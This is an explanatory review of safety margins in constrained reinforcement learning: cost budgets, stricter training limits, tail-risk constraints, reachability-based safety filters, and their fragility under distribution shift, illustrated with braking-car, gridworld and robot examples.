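# Safety margins in reinforcement learning and how they hold up under distribution shift

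## What a safety margin is and what can change after training

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation (the state) and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the reward. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward.

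An agent must stay out of some states, such as a robot arm striking an obstacle, a car touching a wall, or a patient's blood glucose falling below 70 mg/dL. Sensors are noisy and learned models are always slightly wrong, so designers usually keep the agent some distance from the limit, and this buffer is called a safety margin. Designers often base its size on what happened in training, which is a problem if the agent then runs under different conditions. Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions of training (or of a later calibration stage) and those of deployment. Conditions outside the range of the training or calibration data are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

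### Rewards, costs and budgets

The simplest way to discourage a crash is to subtract something from the reward when one happens, but then somebody has to decide how much progress a crash is worth. Much of the work on safe reinforcement learning keeps the two apart. Each action earns a reward and, separately, incurs a cost, for example 1 for every time step in contact with an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises the reward while keeping the cost below a limit. This is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP; "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a study of glucose control on simulated patients absent from training, state the problem in its usual form. Find the policy π that

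maximises E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here R is the reward, C the cost, and sₜ and aₜ the state and action at step t. The discount factor γ, usually just under 1, gives later steps less weight. E is the expected value, the average over many episodes, and d is the cost budget.

Budgets in practice are often well above zero. In navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated environments, *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets the budget at 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps. If each step inside a hazard counts as 1 toward the budget, an agent can be inside hazards for 25 steps of every episode and still satisfy the constraint.

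The constraint also limits only an average. Nine episodes with zero cost and one with a cost of 250 average 25. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the same problem for single steps, since a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. And if the cost registers only collisions, a path that grazes an obstacle has the same zero cost as one that passes a metre away. Hao (2026) points out in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* that methods of this kind limit an expected cost and do not prescribe a clearance.

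### Failure sets and safety filters

Measuring clearance requires specifying which states are unsafe. These states form the failure set. A margin function assigns every state a number that is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it. *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes* (2024) describes the signed distance to the failure set as a common choice in robotics. This is the distance to the set's boundary, with a negative sign for states inside the set.

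The definition doesn't require the margin to be a distance, though. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, learn a margin function from camera images labelled 1 for safe and −1 for failed. The function outputs a classifier score whose sign indicates safe or failed, but a value of 0.4 does not correspond to a physical distance.

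A margin function describes only the present moment. A car heading for a wall at motorway speed still has a positive margin when it is one metre away, even though it can no longer avoid the wall. An action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. Reachability methods address this with a value function that accounts for momentum.

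A safety filter, sometimes called a shield, applies such a measure while the agent runs. It checks each action the policy proposes and replaces or discourages those it classes as unsafe. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes the usual parts: a monitor that outputs the safety margin as a single number, a fallback policy, and a mechanism that determines when the fallback takes over.

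*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) assumes a safety model that lists every state that could follow a given action, and a fallback controller that can keep the agent safe forever from any state in a known set. Its filter allows an action only if all the possible next states lie in that set, and otherwise substitutes the fallback's action. An agent that starts in the set therefore never violates its constraints, provided the safety model includes every transition that can occur in the real environment.

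Kwon and colleagues use a softer filter that makes risky actions less likely without ruling them out. Any filter also has to work in real time. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), this means the filter must meet the control deadline, use an up-to-date estimate of the state, and have a feasible alternative to offer.

### A braking car

Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s towards a wall and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 100 / 10 = 10 m. A policy that starts braking 15 m from the wall has a safety margin of 5 m, the distance left when the car stops.

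Now the road is wet, and the brakes slow the car at only 3 m/s². The car needs 100 / 6 = 16.7 m to stop but has only 15 m, so it hits the wall at a little over 3 m/s. The policy, the wall and the point where braking begins have not changed.

The 5 m margin covers any loss of grip that leaves deceleration at or above 3.3 m/s², the value at which the stopping distance is exactly 15 m. If the designer had tested only on dry asphalt, where deceleration might vary between 4.8 and 5.2 m/s², the margin would have looked generous in every test. A margin absorbs errors up to a certain size, but tests under training conditions only show how large the errors are under those conditions.

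### Four quantities under one name

Papers on safe reinforcement learning use "margin" to mean at least four things. The meaning closest to everyday use is distance from the failure set, such as the car's 5 m.

Unused cost budget is another safety margin. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, call a policy strictly safe if its expected cost is below the limit. Their algorithm starts from a known strictly safe policy and uses the gap between its expected cost and the limit to try other policies without breaking the constraint. Learning is slower when the gap is smaller. In their bound on the reward lost during learning, the leading term is inversely proportional to the gap, so halving the gap doubles that term.

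A margin can also be an allowance for prediction error. Kwon and colleagues' filter forecasts a patient's glucose for each candidate action. The clinical limit for low glucose is 70 mg/dL, but the filter uses a threshold of 80 because the forecast may be too high. The difference of 10 mg/dL is how far the forecast can overestimate glucose before the patient is in danger. This allowance is the same at every reading, unlike the patient's distance from the failure set, which is 50 mg/dL at a reading of 120.

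The remaining meaning is a count of mistakes. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023) defines the margin as the largest number of random actions in a row that the agent could take with only a small chance, 5% in the paper's experiments, of losing more than a user-chosen amount of future reward. In the video game Pong, for example, a player who keeps the ball over the centre of the paddle can make a wrong move without losing the point, but may lose it if the ball is near the edge. This definition measures harm as lost reward and does not use a failure set.

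A margin of 5 in one of these units cannot be compared directly with a margin of 5 in another. For the car travelling at 10 m/s on a dry road, a 5 m margin allows half a second of delay before braking, or five late decisions if the controller acts ten times a second. Alternatively, it allows 2.2 m/s of extra speed, since a car doing 12.2 m/s would just stop in 15 m. These conversions depend on the car's speed and the grip of its tyres. At 20 m/s, the same 5 m allows only a quarter of a second of delay. Converting metres into mistakes therefore requires a model of the dynamics, which may be what differs at deployment.

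An unused budget lacks even a conversion of that kind. If a policy averages a cost of 20 against a limit of 25, we can't tell from those figures how far the agent is from the nearest hazard at a given moment. A claim that one method keeps a "larger margin" than another therefore means little unless both margins are in the same unit and, for mistake counts, use the same tolerance for lost reward.

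### What can change

The phrase "robust to distribution shift" is not very informative unless the shift is specified. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) split each step of interaction into five parts that can change separately: the starting state, the way a state produces an observation, the way the software and hardware carry out the policy, the dynamics, and the reward. They find that the ranking of methods depends on which part changed, and conclude that good results under one shift do not establish robustness to others. The cases that matter most for safety margins do not correspond exactly to these five parts.

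The wet road is a change in dynamics because the same action in the same state now leads to a different next state. The measured distance to the wall is still correct, but the assumed stopping distance is wrong. Such changes can be invisible to the agent. In Kwon and colleagues' simulator, patients differ in how they absorb and respond to insulin, and the policy never observes the parameters that describe these differences.

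Hazards can also move, grow or multiply. If the wall were 6 m closer to the point where the car habitually brakes, the car would crash on a dry road. Hao tested this case with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target past two pillars. The policy received no information about the pillars, so it could learn their usual positions only through the reward. With a penalty for collisions alone, the arm learned to pass 9.6 mm from the pillar's surface. When Hao added a penalty that started 80 mm from the pillar and increased as the arm got closer, the learned clearance grew to 47.9 mm.

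All training used pillars of 30 mm radius, and the tests went up to 55 mm. Subtracting the extra 25 mm from the clearance kept in training leaves about 23 mm with the added penalty, but puts the arm about 15 mm inside the pillar without it. The success rates are consistent with these figures. With the penalty, the arm reached its target without collision in over 88% of episodes at every radius. Without it, the arm did so in under 10% of episodes at the largest radius.

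Making the collision penalty 25 to 50 times larger was not a substitute for the buffer, since it produced a margin in only one or two of ten training runs. This is because a collision penalty of any size is the same whether the arm clears the pillar by 1 mm or 50 mm. The buffer lengthened the path by about 19%. It is also fixed, as Hao says, and does not adjust to the pillar in front of the arm, so a pillar that grew by more than about 48 mm would use it up.

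Other tests in this category add hazards instead of enlarging them. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) trains groups of three agents and then raises the number of agents on a map of the same size. The paper's own controller stayed safe as agents were added, but none of the comparison methods did. A change of payload can also matter in robotic battery recycling, where the hazard depends on the position of the battery's terminals. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) reports that a filter margin chosen for one payload may need retuning for another.

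A change in observations alters what the agent perceives without changing the world itself. If a car's range sensor reads 6 m too far, the car starts braking at 9 m instead of 15 m, but it needs 10 m to stop. Wibowo and colleagues give an example of a shift that input monitoring can miss. An agent starts on the left side of a scene in 70% of episodes, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left in only 30% of episodes, but its camera now mirrors the scene, so it still observes "left" 70% of the time. Because the observation statistics are identical, nothing looks wrong until the agent moves and the picture moves the wrong way.

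Longer episodes can use up a safety margin even if the environment stays the same. If a policy averages an undiscounted cost of 20 per 1,000 steps against a budget of 25 and continues at the same rate, it reaches the budget at step 1,250 and a cost of 40 at step 2,000. Discounting mostly hides this problem, because costs late in a long run add little to the constrained total. With γ = 0.99, the 500th step carries less than 1% of the weight of the first.

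Finally, the agent may reach states that its policy seldom visited in training. Wibowo and colleagues do not count this as a shift, since the environment works as before and only the data are thin. The effect on a margin is similar, because the estimate behind it is poor in the states where the agent now needs it, but the remedy is different. More data from the same environment fixes thin coverage. Liu and colleagues, for example, give each state and action an uncertainty inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, so it is ten times smaller after a hundred visits than after one. More data from dry roads would not help the car on the wet road, because a thousand dry stops would only make its estimate of the dry braking distance more precise.

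### The lava gridworld, 2017 and after

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small puzzle environments that DeepMind published to make safety problems concrete, includes an early and much-cited test of moved hazards. In its "lava world", the agent must cross a grid to reach a goal on the other side of a lava lake, which has a safe bridge over it. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, each step subtracts 1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The agent trains on one map and is tested on another in which the bridge is one cell higher or lower.

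The researchers trained two then-recent deep reinforcement learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each. On the shifted map, the algorithms scored −72.5 and −78.5 on average, even after the researchers dropped the worst quarter of training runs. Some agents ran straight at the lava. Others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode, which alone gives a score of −100. The average mixes these two failures, so we can't tell from it how often an agent entered the lava, which is the only one of the two that is a safety failure in the sense of the failure set.

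Unlike Hao's robot arm, these agents received the full layout at every step, including the lava's new position. But training on a single map had not required them to use the lava's position.

Leike and colleagues suggested two remedies but tested neither. An agent could sense the lava and steer around it, or it could take the route that stays as far as possible from the lava on the training map. That distance is a safety margin, meant for changes the agent cannot observe in time.

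Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tried training on more maps in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. Each map was a five-by-five grid with one lava cell and one goal. A standard agent (DQN) trained on 1,000 maps still walked into lava on new ones. Averaging nine separately trained networks reduced these accidents significantly, as did a learned classifier that blocked actions it predicted to be catastrophic.

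They then tested CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent jumps over lava, and found that averaging several agents made no significant difference. Their plausible explanation is that the fatal action in the gridworld comes one step before the lava, whereas in CoinRun a fatal jump can't be corrected after takeoff. Disagreement among the networks still helped predict an accident one step ahead, at least for agents trained on only ten levels.

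Obstacles remain a hard case. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) compares algorithms on unseen tasks by checking how often they break the conditions of a safety certificate, a mathematical function used as evidence of correct behaviour. On car and robot-arm tasks with obstacles, even algorithms designed to generalise struggled, and some runs broke the conditions more than 90% of the time. The same kinds of algorithm did much better on tasks without obstacles.

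Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models the lava world as a text grid, without training them on the task or explaining the goal. The best possible score is around 40. GPT-5-mini averaged −34 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking −6.5, with large differences between runs. In one failed episode, GPT-5-mini wrongly reasoned that it was in line with the gap and moved up into lava. These are 2025 models, so the scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do. The setup also differs slightly from the 2017 experiment, since the models had no training map that the test map could differ from.

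Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller Qwen models on the task by reinforcement learning and had their clearest success in the lava world, at sizes from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Kenton and colleagues' agents had also mastered their training maps, but they died on new ones.

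## Training to a stricter cost limit than the real one

The most direct way to build a safety margin into a CMDP is to train the agent with a lower cost limit than the one it must meet in use. Otherwise there is usually no margin, because the best policy incurs as much cost as the limit allows whenever reward and cost conflict.

Suppose a delivery robot has two policies. The careful one earns a reward of 10 per episode at an expected cost of 10, and the fast one earns 25 at a cost of 40. A cost limit of 25 rules out using the fast policy every time, but the robot can toss a coin before each episode to choose between them. A fair coin gives an average cost of 25 and an average reward of 17.5. A coin that favours the careful policy keeps the average cost below the limit, but lowers the average reward by half a point for each unit of cost left unused. In any CMDP where the highest-reward policy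 breaks the limit, the optimum is also at the limit, because mixing a little of that policy into one below the limit raises the reward.

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) reports training runs for simulated walking robots with a speed restriction and a cost limit of 25. On the two ant-shaped robots, the average cost was zero after 100,000 interactions, then rose as the policy incurred more of the allowed cost to gain reward. On one of them, the cost temporarily exceeded the limit.

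When the cost limit is 25, a policy with a true cost of 25 has no room for measurement error. If estimates vary by 2 in either direction, a policy that really costs 26.5 will sometimes measure 24.8 and pass. Optimizing for reward makes this worse, because policies that pass only because their cost was underestimated tend to get more reward than those that actually meet the limit. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, used constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard CMDP algorithm, to train robots to reach goals among eight hazards with a limit of 25. In all twelve configurations that used their cost estimators without a margin, the average cost ended above the limit, between 26.3 and 29.9.

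### Lowering the limit by κ

The remedy is to subtract a margin κ from the budget during training:

E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d − κ

Many algorithms for this problem are primal-dual, or Lagrangian. They put a price λ on cost and train the policy on reward minus λ times cost. After each round they adjust the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĵ − (d − κ)))

Here Ĵ is the measured cost and η is a step size. With a budget of 25 and κ = 5, the penalty weight starts to rise once the measured cost passes 20.

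*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal, 2022) works out how large the margin κ must be for one such algorithm. The formula has a term for the limits of the policy's parametrisation, for example as a neural network, and several terms for the finite number of samples and updates, which shrink as training continues. It has no term for a change in the environment.

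The proof assumes that some policy meets the constraint with some margin (the Slater condition). The algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ trajectories to come within ε of the best reward, apart from the error due to the parametrisation. Halving ε therefore takes sixteen times as many trajectories. "Zero violation" refers to the average over all the policies produced in training, so individual policies may still exceed the limit. In a small test on a random problem with ten states, κ = 0.5 eliminated a violation that persisted with κ = 0, at a similar reward.

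Mixing two policies also gives a bound on the reward lost to the margin. Suppose the budget is 25, the margin κ is 5 and a safe policy costs 5. Following the safe policy in a quarter of episodes, and the best policy for the real limit in the rest, brings the average cost down to the stricter limit of 20. The loss is at most a quarter of the difference in reward between the two policies. If the safe policy costs 15, it must run in half of the episodes. The bound therefore depends on κ divided by the gap between the budget and the safe policy's cost, and tightening the limit can lose more reward when even cautious behaviour costs nearly as much as the limit allows.

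### Keeping every episode within the limit

Liu and colleagues aimed for a stronger guarantee that holds in every episode of learning. Their first algorithm starts with a safe policy whose cost is known. It runs that policy until a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the policy's cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. If the true cost is 5 and the limit is 25, the midpoint is 15. From then on, the algorithm picks the most promising policy among those whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit. The estimates are most pessimistic for rarely visited states and actions, so each policy effectively gets its own κ. With high probability, the policy's expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, and the total reward lost over K episodes grows only as √K, up to logarithmic factors.

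The second algorithm is given the cost that a safe policy can achieve, but not the policy itself. It subtracts a margin from the cost limit that shrinks roughly as 1/√k, where k is the episode number. Early on, the margin is so large that no policy can satisfy the tightened limit, so violations can occur, but their total stays below a constant however long learning lasts.

That constant can be enormous. For a problem with 10 states, 5 actions, 10-step episodes and a gap of 5, the published formula at 95% confidence gives a margin larger than the gap for about the first 1.9 billion episodes. The result is valuable as a proof that bounded violation is possible, but nobody would set κ this way in practice.

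Part of the difficulty is unavoidable. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022), Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári prove matching upper and lower bounds on the samples needed for zero violation. Both grow as 1/(ζ²ε²), where ζ is how far below the limit the safest policy can get and ε is the allowed shortfall in reward, so halving ζ quadruples the data required, whatever the algorithm.

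Later work extends these results to other settings. The upper bound in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) grows with the cube of the number of constraints. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, keep every executed policy safe, with high probability, while learning to balance several rewards, and they also cover limits on the cost of a single step. Like Liu and colleagues, they start from a known safe policy, and suggest a cautious rule-based driving controller as an example. If no such policy is known, their guarantee weakens to a constant bound on total violation.

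*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) sets its margin to εζ/32. With costs between 0 and 1 per step, an error target ε of 0.1 and a gap ζ of 0.2 give a margin of only about 0.0006. That is enough to absorb estimation error in an environment whose dynamics are unknown but fixed. All of these guarantees assume fixed dynamics. The known safe policy also depends on this assumption, since a controller that is safe on dry roads may not be safe on wet ones.

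### More data, smaller margin

Lim and Yoo calculate their margin from the data at each update. They run thousands of simulations in parallel, measure how much the cost varies between them, and add a statistical allowance that shrinks as the number of simulations grows. A second allowance covers states left over from earlier policies, but it made little difference.

The table gives their results for the simpler of the two robots. The last column, calculated for this report, shows how far the tightened policy's cost could rise, in percent, before reaching 25.

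| Parallel simulations | Reward, no margin | Cost, no margin | Reward, with margin | Cost, with margin | Rise absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 14.6 | 27.1 | 7.6 | 13.9 | 80% |
| 4,000 | 17.3 | 26.3 | 13.4 | 20.0 | 25% |
| 8,000 | 21.2 | 27.0 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 18% |
| 16,000 | 23.1 | 25.7 | 22.3 | 22.7 | 10% |
| 32,000 | 23.8 | 25.1 | 23.4 | 23.1 | 8% |

The margin reduced the reward by almost half with 2,000 simulations and by under 2% with 32,000. A margin that shrinks as simulations increase is ideal for estimation error but the wrong way round for distribution shift, because the best-trained policy has the least room for a change in its environment. Lim and Yoo did not test their policies under changed dynamics.

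They also found that the margin did not cover some errors during training. When they estimated cost with a learned predictor instead of counting sampled costs, policies trained to the stricter limit still had an average cost above 25 in three of six configurations. The margin allows for sampling noise but not for the predictor's mistakes.

### Limits on the worst episodes

A stricter limit still constrains only the average cost. If 90 of a policy's episodes cost 10 each and the other 10 cost 100 each, the average is 19, which satisfies even a training limit of 20.

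One reply is to limit the tail of the cost distribution. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average cost of the worst 1 − α share of episodes. At α = 0.9 the policy above has a CVaR of 100 and fails. For a random episode cost X, algorithms use an equivalent form that they can optimise along with the policy:

CVaR_α(X) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(X − ν, 0)] / (1 − α) }

The best ν is the cost at which the tail begins, and the second term adds the average excess beyond it.

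Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, went further and sought a limit that holds in every episode. An ordinary CMDP policy does not observe how much cost it has already run up, so it cannot become more careful as the budget runs out. Sauté RL adds the remaining budget z to the state:

z₀ = d, zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − C(sₜ, aₜ)) / γ

In the experiments, this γ is 1, so z is the budget minus the cost so far. Once z falls below zero, a fixed penalty replaces the normal reward at every step. In theory, an infinite penalty produces a policy that stays within budget with probability one, if such a policy exists. But a moderate penalty worked best in the experiments, and very large ones brought back some violations, probably for numerical reasons.

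Sootla and colleagues trained five policies per method and ran each for 100 episodes. On a pendulum swing-up task, the Sauté versions of three standard algorithms stayed within the cost budget in every episode, while CPO and the Lagrangian methods exceeded it in some. Zero violations in 500 episodes is strong evidence of a low violation rate, but is still compatible with a true rate of around 0.6%.

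On a double pendulum task, CPO and a Lagrangian method met the average cost limit even though costs were high from some starting positions, because costs were low from others. Sauté RL performed best overall on this task. On a harder navigation task, Sauté RL exceeded the budget in a few episodes, while the average-cost methods broke the limit regularly, but Sauté RL's average reward was lower. The CVaR method failed on a robot-arm task. It was fairly competitive in navigation, though it still exceeded the budget in many episodes.

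Because the budget is an input to the policy, an operator can change it without retraining, and lowering it could help after a shift. Policies trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 kept to budgets of 40 and 80 better than policies trained only on 60. If the shift raised costs, a policy that tracks its costs could also respond to the budget running down faster than usual. But it learned its responses under the old dynamics, and Sootla and colleagues did not test it under new ones.

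*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) adds a cost budget to the state and uses a shield to adjust the policy's choice of actions. Its bound is again on expected cost and depends on how accurately a learned predictor estimates future cost.

### What κ covers when the dynamics change

In the earlier example, the budget d is 25 and the training limit is 20, so the margin κ is 5. If the policy's average cost in training is exactly 20, a shift that raises it by 20% brings it to 24, which is within budget, but a shift that raises it by 30% brings it to 26, which is over budget. The largest relative rise the margin can absorb is κ / (d − κ), or 25% here. A designer who expected a rise of up to 30% would need a κ of about 5.8.

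Any rise in average cost counts against the same 5 units, whether it comes from worn tyres, extra hazards or a faulty sensor. So κ protects against distribution shift, provided someone can put an upper limit on how much the average cost will increase.

Such a ceiling is hard to find. Suppose that at each step the new dynamics lead to a different next state with probability at most c, that episodes last 1,000 steps, and that each step costs at most 1. The probability that the episode has diverged from its original course by step t is at most c × t, and every later step might incur the full cost. The total cost could therefore rise by up to about 500,000 × c, so a κ of 5 is certain to be enough only if c is at most 1 in 100,000. Most real changes raise the cost by far less than this worst case, but we cannot tell from the training data how much less.

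*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar calculation for prediction errors in a method that learns from recorded data. The method's guarantee holds only if the error per step, multiplied by the number of steps, stays below the margin. With a margin of 5 over 1,000 steps, the error must be below 0.005 per step. The paper acknowledges that states far outside the training data can break this condition.

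A second limitation is that no uniform κ can separate a policy that brakes just in time from one that brakes early, because both have zero cost in training. The car in the earlier example never touches the wall on a dry road, so its training cost is zero and it satisfies any limit, however strict. On a wet road it crashes every time. If each step against the wall has a cost of 1 and the car stays there for 30 steps, its total cost rises from 0 to 30.

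Ma, Chen and colleagues tested such a case in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025). An agent crosses a four-by-six grid to a target and incurs a cost for hitting a block or leaving the grid. In training, every move goes as intended, so a short path close to the blocks and a longer detour both have zero cost. In the test environment, the agent sometimes slips, which makes the short path dangerous. An algorithm with an ordinary constraint learned the short path, and would have learned it under a lower limit too.

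Ma and colleagues' own algorithm learned the detour. It requires the constraint to hold under the worst dynamics in a chosen set. This amounts to giving each policy its own margin κ, equal to the most its cost could rise within that set, so the short path needs a large margin while the detour needs a small one. Penalties that vary with the state, covered in a later section, can also make caution depend on the route.

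In robust training, the dynamics that are worst for reward may differ from those that are worst for safety. Ma and colleagues prove that the usual search for a penalty weight on cost can then miss the best policy. Their numerical illustration overstates the problem, because it requires a quantity to equal 1 when that quantity cannot exceed 2/9. For requirements that a policy can meet, their formulas give a gap of under 2% of the reward. A more serious weakness is that the constraint violation their theorem allows grows with the size of the set of possible dynamics, so the guarantee is loosest for the largest shifts.

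The set must also contain the dynamics the policy actually meets. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a policy to meet tightened limits under every sampled model of the dynamics, and its proof relies on at least one sample being close to the true dynamics. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) instead considers all dynamics within a set distance of the training model. Under two common distance measures, KL and chi-squared divergence, these dynamics include only transitions that the training model can already produce. A slip that was impossible in training is therefore excluded, however large the set's radius.

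## Keeping away from states that lead to failure: reachability values and barrier functions

A stricter cost limit can't distinguish early braking from late braking. Distance to the failure set gives an earlier warning but ignores momentum, so a drone 2 m above the ground has the same margin whether it is hovering or falling at 15 m/s. A more useful measure is how close the agent will come to failure even if it does everything right from now on.

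That number is the reachability value. Write ℓ for the margin function, which is positive outside the failure set. *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters for different robot bodies, defines the value of a state s as

V(s) = max over policies of [ min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ) ], with s₀ = s

V(s) is the smallest margin the agent will have if it acts as safely as possible from s onwards. When the braking car is 15 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s on a dry road, ℓ is 15 m and V is 5 m. If V is zero or negative, no sequence of actions can prevent failure.

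Control engineers traditionally compute V by dividing the state space into a grid, a method known as Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, six variables require a trillion points. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual limit at fewer than six variables. Learning V from experience avoids the grid, but needs a version of the definition that a learning algorithm can use.

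### The discounted safety Bellman equation

The smallest margin from now on is either the current one or the smallest one after the next step, whichever is lower. This gives an equation that links each state to its successors:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }

Here s′ is the state that follows action a. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually solve such equations by starting from a guess for V and repeatedly replacing it with the value of the right side.

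That procedure can fail here because the equation may have many solutions. For example, if a parked robot has a margin of 3 and can only stay where it is, the equation becomes V = min{3, V}. This is true for V = 3 but also for V = 0 and V = −10, so a learner that starts from a guess of −10 never changes it.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this problem with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

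V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }

*λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends at s and the smallest margin is ℓ(s). With probability γ, it continues and the smallest margin is the lower of ℓ(s) and the value of the next state. The equation above is the average of these two margins, weighted by their probabilities.

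For the parked robot with γ = 0.9, the only solution is now 3. A guess of −10 becomes 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8.7 after one update and −7.53 after two, so the error shrinks from 13 to 11.7 to 10.53. In larger problems, each update also multiplies the largest difference between two guesses by at most γ, because taking a minimum or maximum never increases that difference. Such an update is called a contraction. It has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting point.

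Fisac and colleagues checked values learned by Q-learning against analytic and numerical solutions. They then learned safe sets and control policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

### A chain of five states

Suppose a robot moves along a track towards a drop. The track is dry at A and B but icy from C onwards, where the robot can only slide. State E is the bottom of the drop and the only failure state.

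| State | Possible moves | Margin ℓ | Exact V | V with γ = 0.9 | V with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay, or forward to B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | back to A, or forward to C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | slides to D | 2 | −1 | −0.52 | 1 |
| D | slides to E | 1 | −1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| E | stays | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The calculation runs backwards from E. With γ = 0.9, the value of D is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, and the value of C is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.52. B keeps its full margin of 3 because the robot can still turn back. Between B and C, the distance margin falls by only 1, but V falls from 3 to −0.52 because the robot can no longer avoid the drop once it reaches C.

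With γ = 0.5, C has a value of 1 and appears safe, although the robot is two steps from failure. Discounting can only overestimate the exact value, because it mixes in some of the current margin, which is never lower than the smallest margin to come.

Even with γ close to 1, the discounted value can miss a failure that is far enough ahead. Suppose a robot is certain to fail, but its margin stays at 1 until it suddenly drops to −1. With γ = 0.99, the robot's state gets a positive value, meaning safe, whenever the drop is 69 or more steps away, or about seven seconds at ten actions per second. Raising γ towards 1 during training reduces this error.

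Two papers criticise this use of discounting. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it ad hoc because Fisac and colleagues inserted γ into the update without deriving it from a goal defined over whole trajectories. It adds that an approximate learner is not guaranteed to reach the exact solution. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different discounted equation that preserves the exact solution's boundary between safe and doomed states, and its numerical experiments agree closely with grid solutions.

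### Overriding the agent at a threshold

To use V as a safety filter, a designer needs the value of each action as well as each state. The action value, Q(s, a), is the smallest future margin if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The filter lets the task policy's action through if Q(s, a) is above a threshold δ. Otherwise it executes the action with the highest Q.

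On the chain, moving forward from B has an exact value of −1, so a filter with δ = 0 blocks the move and sends the robot back to A. If the learned Q is too high by 1.5, the move scores 0.5 and the filter allows it. A filter with δ = 1 would still block it, while allowing the harmless move from A to B, which has a value of 3.

In general, δ must be at least the largest amount by which the learned value can exceed the true value. Here the true value is what the learned fallback policy actually achieves, which may be lower than the optimum. If ℓ is in metres, so is δ, and a designer can set it as a physical clearance. But a larger δ also restricts the robot more, and at δ = 3 it can never leave A.

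A change in dynamics instead alters the true value. If ice spreads to B, so that the robot slides from there too, the true value of B falls from 3 to −1. The filter still uses the old value of 3, so any δ below 3 lets the robot move from A onto the ice. A threshold large enough for ordinary learning errors can therefore be far too small for a change that removes the agent's way back.

### Sim-to-Lab-to-Real: a walking robot in furnished rooms

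Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, built a filter of this kind for a four-legged robot that navigates by camera. One policy steers the robot towards the target, and a backup policy, trained with the discounted safety equation, keeps it away from obstacles. The team started γ at 0.8 and raised it towards 1 during training. They reversed the signs, so positive values mean danger, but otherwise used the method above. Seo and colleagues solve the same equation inside a learned world model, the subject of a later section.

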